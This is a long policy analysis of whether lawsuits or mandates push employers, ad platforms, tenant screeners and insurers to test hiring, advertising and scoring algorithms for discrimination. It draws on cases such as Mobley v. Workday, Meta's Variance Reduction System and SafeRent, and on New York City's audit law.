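Unlike lenders, most employers have no examiners who ask to see their test results. If the threat of lawsuits is enough to make firms test, employers should be testing their hiring algorithms. Regulation could also explain some of that testing, because federal contractors faced compliance reviews until 2025 and New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since 2023. But the reviews had been weak since the 1980s, and the city has hardly enforced its law.

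### Employment exams after *Griggs*

Employers faced much the same decision about written exams half a century ago. The Center for Labor and Management (1969) at the University of Iowa reported that a growing number of employers were using psychological tests to decide whom to hire and promote, sometimes inappropriately or with poorly qualified staff. That year, an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the charges filed under Title VII involved testing.

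After *Griggs*, an employer whose exam rejected more Black applicants than white ones could validate the exam, stop using it, or keep using it without validation and risk a lawsuit. Validating an exam means studying whether it measures something the job requires.

The 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures described three kinds of validation study. The first compares exam scores with performance on the job. The second shows that the exam is a sample of the work itself, like a typing test for a typist. The third shows that the exam measures a trait, such as attention to detail, and that the trait matters for the job. An employer could avoid validating its exam by showing that the exam had no adverse impact, or by changing or dropping it.

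For a small employer, dropping the exam was often the sensible choice. Suppose an exam is useful and its scores have a true correlation of 0.2 with job performance. An employer needs about 190 people in the job to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation at the usual level of significance. With 30 people, the chance is less than one in five. The employer could therefore pay for a study and still have no significant result to show a court. The guidelines let employers pool their data in a joint study, but someone had to organize it.

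Some employers gave up their exams. A *Wall Street Journal* headline in September 1975 read "Job Tests Are Dropped." But there is no reliable national count of how many employers validated their exams, dropped them or kept them unvalidated. A law review note from the period, *Employment Testing and the Federal Executive Agency Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, describes exams as pervasive but says that even the number in use is difficult to estimate.

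Court records cover only employers that were sued, but they show that lawsuits led to some validation studies, which could come very late. In *Albemarle*, the paper company had been using its exams for years when it hired an industrial psychologist to validate them shortly before the trial. He spent half a day at the plant, and the Supreme Court found his study defective.

An employer that drops an exam for fear of a suit has responded to litigation risk without testing anything. It may also have replaced the exam with an interview, which can be just as biased and is harder to check. Employers can likewise drop an algorithm instead of testing it.

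### What hiring vendors tested before the first settlement

The review of 18 vendors found that in 2019 the websites of HireVue and pymetrics already described tests for adverse impact. The first settlement over bias in algorithmic hiring came four years later, so the two vendors were not reacting to a settlement. They may have been anticipating lawsuits or marketing to customers, but it is impossible to tell which from their websites.

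Auditors who worked under New York City's law provide a better clue. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners. The law requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum and does not mention the four-fifths rule. Yet nine interviewees described that rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients. The clients presumably cared about the rule's 0.8 threshold because of federal discrimination law. So even when a mandate made a firm run the audit, the risk of a discrimination case seems to have determined what the firm considered a good result.

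The first settlement came in an unusual case. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that its application software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The agency counted more than 200 rejected applicants in the United States. One of them reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, or at most about $1,800 per rejected applicant.

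*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that this was not a typical disparate-impact case, because the software screened out every older applicant. Anyone could have found the problem by reading the software's settings, and any applicant could have found it by changing one field on a form. The case gave employers a good reason to look for rules like that one, but much less reason to measure selection rates, which would show whether a model without such a rule rejects one group far more often than another.

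### *Mobley v. Workday*

The case against Workday should worry vendors more. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases, and Workday denies this.

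In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it acts as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of the work of advancing and rejecting applicants to its software. She dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. Before this ruling, a vendor could reasonably expect rejected applicants to sue its customers instead. A vendor that believed the agency theory would have to count all its customers' applicants when estimating its possible losses.

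Workday's possible losses then grew. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group action over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 a ruling also allowed the plaintiffs' California-law claims to proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

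Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the new classes, and the other asks the judge to break up the age group. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. It says that two companies built the three challenged features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

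This is the *Dukes* argument, with customers' settings in place of store managers' discretion. If the judge accepts Workday's account, applicants may have to sue over each employer's settings separately, and vendors of configurable software will face a much smaller threat of lawsuits.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence that its tools scored most of the 15,000. By its count, 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 had not, and applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups of employers. This may well be a good reason to break up the group of applicants, but it is very weak evidence about whether the features are fair, because rejection is the normal result of a job application. The plaintiffs' own figures for Workday's recruiting system in 2024 are 356 million applications and 27 million offers, or about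 one offer for every 13 applications.

The age claim is the furthest advanced, but nobody has yet tested it statistically in court. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. The judge has not ruled on any of these arguments, and the hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027.

There is no public evidence that *Mobley* has made any vendor or employer test more, or earlier, than before. Law firms have told them to, but clients may not have acted on the advice. It is also advertising, and is evidence only of what lawyers think their clients should worry about.

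The lack of evidence is not very informative either, because companies may leave no public trace of their testing if lawyers direct it, as Maatman and colleagues advise. Workday runs its own tests, for example, but outsiders can't see whether it changed them after Mobley sued. Better evidence would be a vendor holding back models it would have released before July 2024, or customers starting to demand test results in their contracts.

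The case could even discourage some testing. Workday's defence is that its customers make the decisions, which would be harder for a vendor to argue if it tracked selection rates at every customer and adjusted its software in response. But a vendor that avoids such monitoring will not learn much about what its software does at those customers. The effect on incentives is speculation, and Workday may do more monitoring than outsiders know.

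### New York City's mandate

New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires testing. Since July 2023, it has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

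The law does not require the employer to fix a tool that performs badly. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under this law, but they can still bring a discrimination claim under other laws.

Few employers have posted audits. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for them as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5 percent. That figure isn't an estimate for the whole city, because the sample came mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, and the researchers had added employers they already knew had posted audits to the list they sampled from.

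*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search that found more audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

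The city did very little about this. More than a year after enforcement began, it had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests one reason. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

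The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 came from lists of employers that had published audits. So the department reviewed companies that had at least tried to comply and skipped those that had posted nothing.

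The agency has since agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of bias audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become more structured, but they work for a consultancy that sells bias audits. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

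### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

Some of those 95 percent of employers may have been complying with the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and the employer largely decides for itself whether its tool does. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

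An employer that gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight in a decision, and the interview and work history 30 percent each, needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 33 percent and raises the interview's to 34, it can argue that it does not need one, although the software and the applicants are the same. Few employers use weights this explicit, so it is easier to argue either way about whether they need an audit.

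Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance," meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

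Some employers had stopped using the tools, much as others had dropped their exams in the 1970s. One told the researchers that it used them for jobs elsewhere but not in New York City. A lawyer at Morrison & Foerster told Columbia News Service that he had heard of employers giving up AI screening, and that some of his clients worried their applicants would be less diverse as a result. Whether the change helped applicants depends on how the employers now choose among them, and no law requires employers to audit their recruiters.

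This undermines a mandate's main advantage, because an inspector can easily spot a missing test only if they know which firms had to test. A bank examiner can ask a lender for a list of its models, but Wright and colleagues describe the city's department as having no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department can act without a complaint but rarely does. Either way, usually nobody challenges an employer's own view of whether it needs an audit.

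### What the published audits measured

As written, the law requires testing before use, since an employer may not use an unaudited tool. But Gerchick and colleagues found that 75 percent of the audit reports used data from real applicants whom the tool had already assessed. An employer new to a tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants. This gives it some information before it starts using the tool, although its own jobs and cutoffs may be quite different. The law also requires the employer to disclose when it first used the tool, but the researchers could not find that date in 86 percent of the audits.

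Another 16 percent of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data. These audits could have been proper pre-deployment tests, but some were worthless. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit didn't test the algorithm at all.

Sharing data between employers causes a further problem. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seem to include results from the same underlying analyses. This is roughly how a vendor would spread the cost of one test across its customers, but an applicant to JetBlue can learn very little from the shared results about how JetBlue uses the tool.

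Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in their sample, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 percent of audits. These findings are roughly consistent, because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about half of the reports would include at least one. Some low ratios come from very small samples. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023) compared five early audits and found ratios as low as 0.33 at The Hartford, an insurer that had audited about 140 applications for each of two jobs. Morgan Stanley, with 263,064 applications, reported no ratio below 0.90.

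Missing data could hide larger gaps. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the law excludes those people from the ratios. In the earlier example, the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio is 0.80. If there were also 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they do not think likely. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

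An auditor who wanted a good result could probably get one, because the city gives so little guidance on choosing data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The auditors also said that some vendors did not want to share data. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half of its applicants were women.

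More encouragingly, one auditor said in an interview that clients come to accept a bad result. The auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with "oh, no, we must have given you the wrong data" and ending in acceptance. Some of those clients were apparently learning about a disparity for the first time, although they had been exposed to Title VII suits for as long as they had been hiring. This weakens the view that exposure to lawsuits is enough to make employers check for disparities.

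### Audits that employers paid for and did not publish

Several auditors told Wright and colleagues in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. The auditors also had the impression that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and did not reply when they asked about it.

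The obvious explanation is fear of lawsuits, since applicants could use a posted audit as evidence and the city offers employers no protection. Withholding the audit is cheap. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. If an employer sees a 2 percent chance of paying that much, its expected fine is about $11,000. If publishing the audit would raise the chance of a $10 million discrimination suit by half a percentage point, the expected cost would be $50,000.

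The explanation is plausible, and lawyers were discussing the danger at the time. One told Fleischer-Black that litigators or competitors could collect the details of published audits. But Wright and colleagues present this explanation only as something that legal counsel "may advise", and nobody has documented an employer withholding an audit for this reason. Employers may also have feared bad publicity. Some may have seen the results and then decided that the law didn't cover their tool, or stopped using it. Others reasoned that they had to give the summary only to applicants, not to the public.

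Under most of these explanations, the worst audits would go unpublished, so we can't use a shortage of bad published results to choose between them. A safe harbour would provide better evidence. If the city could promise that plaintiffs could not use a published audit, and many more employers then posted theirs, fear of lawsuits would probably be why they had held back. But a city cannot make that promise about federal claims.

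Fear of lawsuits may have kept these employers from publishing the audit, but they did run it. This effect is narrower than the third answer predicts, although the auditors could not have met employers who were too afraid to hire an auditor.

A change in the city's rules in April 2023 offers a rough test of why employers hired auditors. Companies had been preparing for a broad law, but the final rules clarified that an employer needed an audit only if a tool's score outweighed the other factors in a decision. Paul White, who audits workforce practices at the consultancy Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients then put their audits aside, saying that humans were involved enough in their decisions.

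The companies stopped the audits when they decided that the city no longer required them, although Title VII had not changed that month. Rejected applicants could sue them in May on the same grounds as in March, and the audits would have been just as useful for finding and fixing a disparity. If the threat of a suit had been reason enough to pay for the audits, the companies should have finished them.

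These were only several clients of one auditor, and some may have continued testing in private, because an audit that an employer must publish is riskier than one it can keep to itself. White himself thinks companies need to check for bias whether or not they use AI, and large employers have collected the necessary data for decades. But this is one of the few cases in which a mandate changed while the threat of lawsuits stayed the same, and the publicly visible testing changed with the mandate.

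## Housing: what changed at companies that were sued

Private landlords, like employers, can be sued for discrimination, but generally no examiners check them for it. Since 2018, plaintiffs have sued two companies that landlords use to fill their flats: Facebook, which shows housing ads, and a tenant-screening company now called SafeRent.

A company facing such a suit can stop using its algorithm, restrict it or test it. If it stops showing landlords a score, the score can't harm anyone, but the company doesn't learn whether the score was fair. If it restricts the algorithm, such as by removing age from the inputs, it won't know whether the disparity shrank until it measures. A settlement that changes a product is therefore not necessarily evidence that the company tested it.

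### Facebook's 2019 settlement

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers hide housing ads from African Americans. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups sued in 2018, and HUD filed its own complaint that August. Facebook settled with the groups in March 2019 and agreed to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code (Fortune, 2019). Ads aimed at a location had to cover a radius of at least 15 miles.

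These restrictions on advertisers did not cover delivery, the stage at which Facebook's own software selects who in the target audience sees an ad. In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found a way to test delivery from outside the company. They ran pairs of ads with the same targeting, so any difference in who saw them had to come from the platform, not the advertiser. The audiences were still skewed by gender and race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and builds on it.

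The settlement also restricted a tool called Lookalike Audience, which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook removed age, gender and ZIP code from the comparison and renamed the tool Special Ad Audience. Sapiezynski and other outside researchers later audited it and showed publicly that the demographic bias persisted. Lenders run into the same problem when they drop one input at a time.

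It is unclear whether Facebook, since renamed Meta, had measured skewed ad delivery before anybody sued. Meta's 2023 white paper, *Toward fairness in personalized ads*, describes several dozen specialists who spent much of "the last several years" on fairness in advertising. It presents this work as a response to concerns that outside researchers and civil rights auditors raised around 2019. HUD's complaint, which also covered delivery, was pending for most of that time. The work is therefore reasonable evidence that Meta responded to legal and public pressure, but weak evidence that companies will test their algorithms before they face such pressure.

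### How Meta measures and corrects an ad's audience

The Justice Department took over HUD's case, sued Meta in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta had let advertisers target by protected characteristics, and that both Special Ad Audience and the ad delivery software discriminated. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

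The civil penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum. That is less than the $200,000 test in the earlier examples, so a company worried only about the penalty would not have bought the test. But Meta had more at stake, because the deal would lapse and the Justice Department would go on with the lawsuit if it was not satisfied with the new system by the end of 2022. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to meet with the department every month to go over its latest tests of the system and those it planned next. The lawsuit therefore led to testing before use for the new system, but not for the original product.

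The VRS begins with an ad's eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time. It takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and ZIP code, using a version of the method that lenders use.

Once the ad is running, the system compares the eligible audience with the people who are seeing the ad. Suppose the figures for a flat in a mixed city are:

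| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 25% | 15% | 50% | 10% |
| Times the ad has appeared | 15% | 10% | 65% | 10% |

The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

½ × (10 + 5 + 15 + 0) = 15%

This is the share of the ad's appearances, or impressions, that would have to go to people in other groups for the two rows to match. Meta calculates the variance for sex the same way.

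The system then tries to close the gap by changing the ad's bids. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user, and the one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to click on the ad or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If the software predicts that Black users are less likely to click on the ad for the flat, the ad will lose more of the auctions to reach them. Suppose the bid is 10, the predicted rate is 2 percent and the quality score is 0.05. The ad's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, and it loses to an ad with a total of 0.28. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.29 and the ad wins. The system can also lower bids for users in a group that is seeing the ad too often.

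A machine-learning model raises or lowers each bid. It receives the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. Some lenders also keep demographic data out of their scoring models.

The VRS can measure an ad's audience only after people have begun to see the ad, so it is not a test before use in the ordinary sense. Imana and colleagues found that it took a few hours to have any effect. But an ad's audience depends on which other ads are competing that day, so testing in advance could not fully replace monitoring.

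### What the reviewer and outside researchers found

Meta and the Justice Department agreed in January 2023 on how many housing ads had to stay below a variance of 10 percent, and how many below 5 percent. An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked Meta's results every four months. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its fifth report, Meta met every target. These are the results for ads that appeared more than 1,000 times:

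| Variance | Required share of ads | Share in May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they started from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, which makes the match less impressive. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it built an artificial dataset to check how Meta's sampling, privacy protections and race estimates might affect the results. It found that the results were sensitive to some of these choices, such as how certain Meta had to be before counting a user as a member of a racial group, but considered the choices reasonable. Meta also proposed Guidehouse for the job and paid its fees, although the Justice Department had to approve the appointment.

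To measure how much difference the VRS made, Imana and colleagues bought ads and ran each one twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switched on the VRS, and once without the label. Meeting a target does not show that difference, because it involves no comparison with ads that ran without the VRS. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, and the researchers repeated each comparison with three audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records, for 36 comparisons in all.

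The racial variance was above 10 percent in all 18 ads without Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) and below 10 percent in all 18 with it. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the VRS ads as the baseline, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. Still, ads likely to attract very different people reached similar audiences when the VRS was on, as intended. The variance by sex was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 cases, so there was less to correct.

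Despite the improvement, the VRS ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. With the hair-product ad, which the researchers expected to reach mostly Black women, both groups saw less of the ad in four of six comparisons. Meta can therefore reduce the variance without showing the ad to any more people in the underserved group. When Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget instead, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS did. The loss of reach therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

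Imana and colleagues also found gaps in what the settlement measures. It counts impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced between the sexes. It also gives every ad equal weight. Meta has to keep racial variance below 10 percent for 81 percent of larger ads, but could in principle choose the biggest campaigns as the 19 percent that exceed the limit. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the biggest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of impressions. The researchers present this as a hypothetical and do not accuse Meta of doing it.

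The agreement was due to expire on June 27, 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the VRS running since. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, but the department last updated it in January 2025. Meta's documentation for advertisers still describes limits on targeting housing ads by age. Outsiders can check those limits much more easily than the VRS, since any advertiser can see which options are missing, whereas someone would have to buy pairs of ads again to find out whether Meta still corrects delivery.

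### SafeRent's score

The other lawsuits concern the reports that landlords buy about applicants. About 90 percent of landlords use them, according to The Markup (2020). SafeRent's reports could include a score and a recommendation to accept or decline the applicant.

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, who had housing vouchers (public subsidies that pay part of a tenant's rent), sued SafeRent in Massachusetts in 2022. They alleged that SafeRent's score for rental applicants relied heavily on credit history and did not account for vouchers, even though a voucher made it much more likely that the landlord would get paid. They said this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants, who have lower median credit scores. If they were right, SafeRent could have made its model less discriminatory, and perhaps more accurate, by including whether an applicant had a voucher.

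SafeRent replied that it only supplied information and that landlords made the decisions. The Justice Department supported the plaintiffs on this point, and the judge refused to dismiss those claims, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The parties settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or a score-based recommendation for applicants with vouchers. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

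The settlement mostly stops SafeRent from scoring voucher holders. It requires testing only if SafeRent later wants to use a new score, which an independent organization acceptable to the plaintiffs would first have to validate, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. This requirement to test before use is stronger than New York City's because the plaintiffs have a say in who does the testing. But SafeRent can avoid it indefinitely by not scoring voucher holders. Landlords are then supposed to consider these applicants' full records, which may well be fairer, but a landlord's judgement is harder to test than a score.

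It is unclear what testing SafeRent did before the suit, but an earlier lawsuit had given it a warning. SafeRent was formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, according to Greater Boston Legal Services' *Preliminary Approval of Settlement Granted in Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action* (2024). Under that name, it had been defending a discrimination suit over its criminal record checks since 2018. If one lawsuit were enough to make a company examine its other products, SafeRent should have examined its score, and a check for racial disparities might have led it to the voucher problem. It may have run such a check and decided that it could defend the result. The case settled before any court ruled on whether the score discriminated.

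### CoreLogic and the landlord's choices

The earlier case began with an application for a flat in Connecticut. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, to move in with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, screened him with a CoreLogic product called CrimSAFE and rejected him. The reason turned out to be a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn. He moved in more than a year after the rejection.

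CrimSAFE is a filter, not a model that learns from data. The Second Circuit's ruling in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) describes how it works. The landlord chooses which types of offence to look for, whether to include charges that have not led to a conviction, and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. CoreLogic then searches its database and reports any match. The landlord can let its staff see only whether a record exists, as WinnResidential did with its on-site managers.

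CoreLogic or a landlord could easily test such a filter by running it on past applicants with a shorter search period, or without charges that didn't lead to a conviction, and counting how many people of each race it would flag. CoreLogic is better placed to do this because it handles applications for many landlords, while any one landlord may have too few for a meaningful result. WinnResidential said in a legal filing that it did not know the facts behind the criminal background findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. It is unclear whether CoreLogic had compared outcomes by race before the suit.

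The courts have changed direction on whether a vendor like CoreLogic is liable. In 2019 a federal judge let the case proceed, partly because CoreLogic had advertised that it could improve landlords' "Fair Housing compliance," according to Cohen Milstein's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. After a trial in 2023, the judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the landlord had made the housing decision. Law360's *Tenant Screener Can Be Liable Under FHA, Feds Tell 2nd Circ* (2023) reports that the federal government told the appeals court the ruling was wrong.

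On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit agreed with the government that the Fair Housing Act does not exempt any type of company. But it ruled for CoreLogic because WinnResidential had set the criteria and made the decision, so CoreLogic had not caused the rejection. The court also overturned the one finding against CoreLogic, under a credit reporting law (Orrick, *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability, reverses FCRA ruling*, 2026), which left the company with no liability after almost eight years of litigation.

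A vendor could reasonably conclude that selling a filter with many settings is safer than recommending whom to accept. SafeRent's score differs from such a filter because the company itself decided how to weigh an applicant's credit history. The ruling does not bind courts in Massachusetts, but it gives vendors whose customers choose the settings a good defence in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Workday is making a similar argument about its hiring software. Where the argument succeeds for a tenant-screening vendor, applicants can still sue the landlord, but the vendor has less reason to test its product.

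The Second Circuit also ruled that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit that had joined the suit, had no right to sue. The Center had spent money responding to CrimSAFE, but the court held that an organization cannot create its own injury this way. The ruling matters because a fair housing group that hears from many tenants is more likely than any one of them to notice a pattern.

### Companies that nobody sued

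The Justice Department said in January 2023 that the monitoring of Meta should send "a strong signal" to the rest of the industry. Arroyo's lawyer had similarly told The Markup in 2020 that tenant screening companies needed to "take a serious look at the outcomes" of their products to avoid liability.

The settlements and rulings contain no evidence that any other advertising platform, screening company or landlord tested its algorithms because of what happened to Meta, SafeRent or CoreLogic. Such evidence would be unlikely to appear there, since these documents deal with the companies in court. Better evidence would be a rival publishing measurements of its own ad delivery, or a screening company paying for independent validation without a court order.

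The closest thing to a comparison is between Meta's housing ads and its job and credit ads. The 2022 settlement covered only housing ads, but Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that it would extend the VRS to job and credit ads. Discrimination law covers those ads too, and Meta had already settled a suit over how advertisers targeted them. But Meta and the government had not agreed on variance targets for job and credit ads, and no reviewer was checking those ads.

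Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad with no label and with housing, job and credit labels. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the audience when the ad had no label, and 43 to 44 percent when it was labelled as a housing ad, close to the researchers' baseline of 42 percent. When it was labelled as a job or credit ad, the audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black, a difference from the baseline that would have exceeded the 10 percent limit for housing ads.

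This was only one ad, shown to three audiences, and Meta may have fixed the difference since. But Meta had already built the system and was using it on housing ads, so ignorance and development costs can't easily explain why it did so much less for the other two kinds of ad. The most obvious difference is that only housing ads had a court-enforced target and someone checking whether Meta met it.

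## Insurance: testing where discrimination law reaches less far

Insurers were setting prices with statistics long before lenders or employers used algorithms, and they can use their claims records to see how well their models predict. But most have lacked a legal reason to check whether a model treats racial groups differently, because state laws against unfair discrimination mainly require prices to track expected losses. Many states also forbid insurers to use race itself, but a model without race as an input complies with that rule regardless of its effect on Black customers.

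If the threat of discrimination suits makes firms test, insurers should test for racial disparities less than lenders do. We should expect the same if inspections make firms test, because state examiners have traditionally checked whether insurers' prices match expected costs, not whether they differ by race. A lack of testing by insurers would therefore fit both explanations. The few states that started asking insurers about race provide better evidence, because they did so without making it much easier for customers to sue.

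### When a price counts as unfair

Suppose an insurer's drivers fall into two racial groups, with average claims of $800 a year per driver in one and $1,000 in the other. The insurer charges everyone 1.25 times their expected claims, so the average premiums are $1,000 and $1,250. This is fair by the traditional insurance standard. In a disparate-impact case, the insurer would have to justify the $250 gap, and it could still lose if another model predicted claims about as well and produced a smaller gap. State insurance law has generally not required insurers to look for such a model.

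If the second group paid $1,400 instead, its markup would be 1.4 and the price would be hard to defend under either standard. But the insurer would discover this only by comparing premiums with claims for each racial group, and most insurers outside health care don't record race. So a firm may be violating even the narrower rule without knowing it.

Insurers face less risk of discrimination suits under federal law than lenders do. A customer can sue any insurer for deliberate race discrimination, but no federal statute gives car or life insurance customers a disparate-impact claim like the one borrowers have had. The Fair Housing Act may cover homeowners' insurance, but insurers have a defence that landlords lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law that isn't specifically about insurance does not apply if it would interfere with a state's regulation of insurance.

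### *Huskey v. State Farm*

The main private lawsuit to test that exposure began in December 2022, when Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, sued State Farm in Illinois. Riian Wynn, who is also Black, joined her the next year. They alleged that software State Farm used to flag possibly fraudulent claims was biased against Black customers, who had to do more paperwork and wait longer. Wynn said her claim took months longer than a neighbour's and ended in less coverage.

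In September 2023 the judge dismissed two of the homeowners' Fair Housing Act claims and let one proceed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. She found that they "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities in their statistics (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms*, 2023). She also rejected the McCarran-Ferguson defence but said this could change as the case developed.

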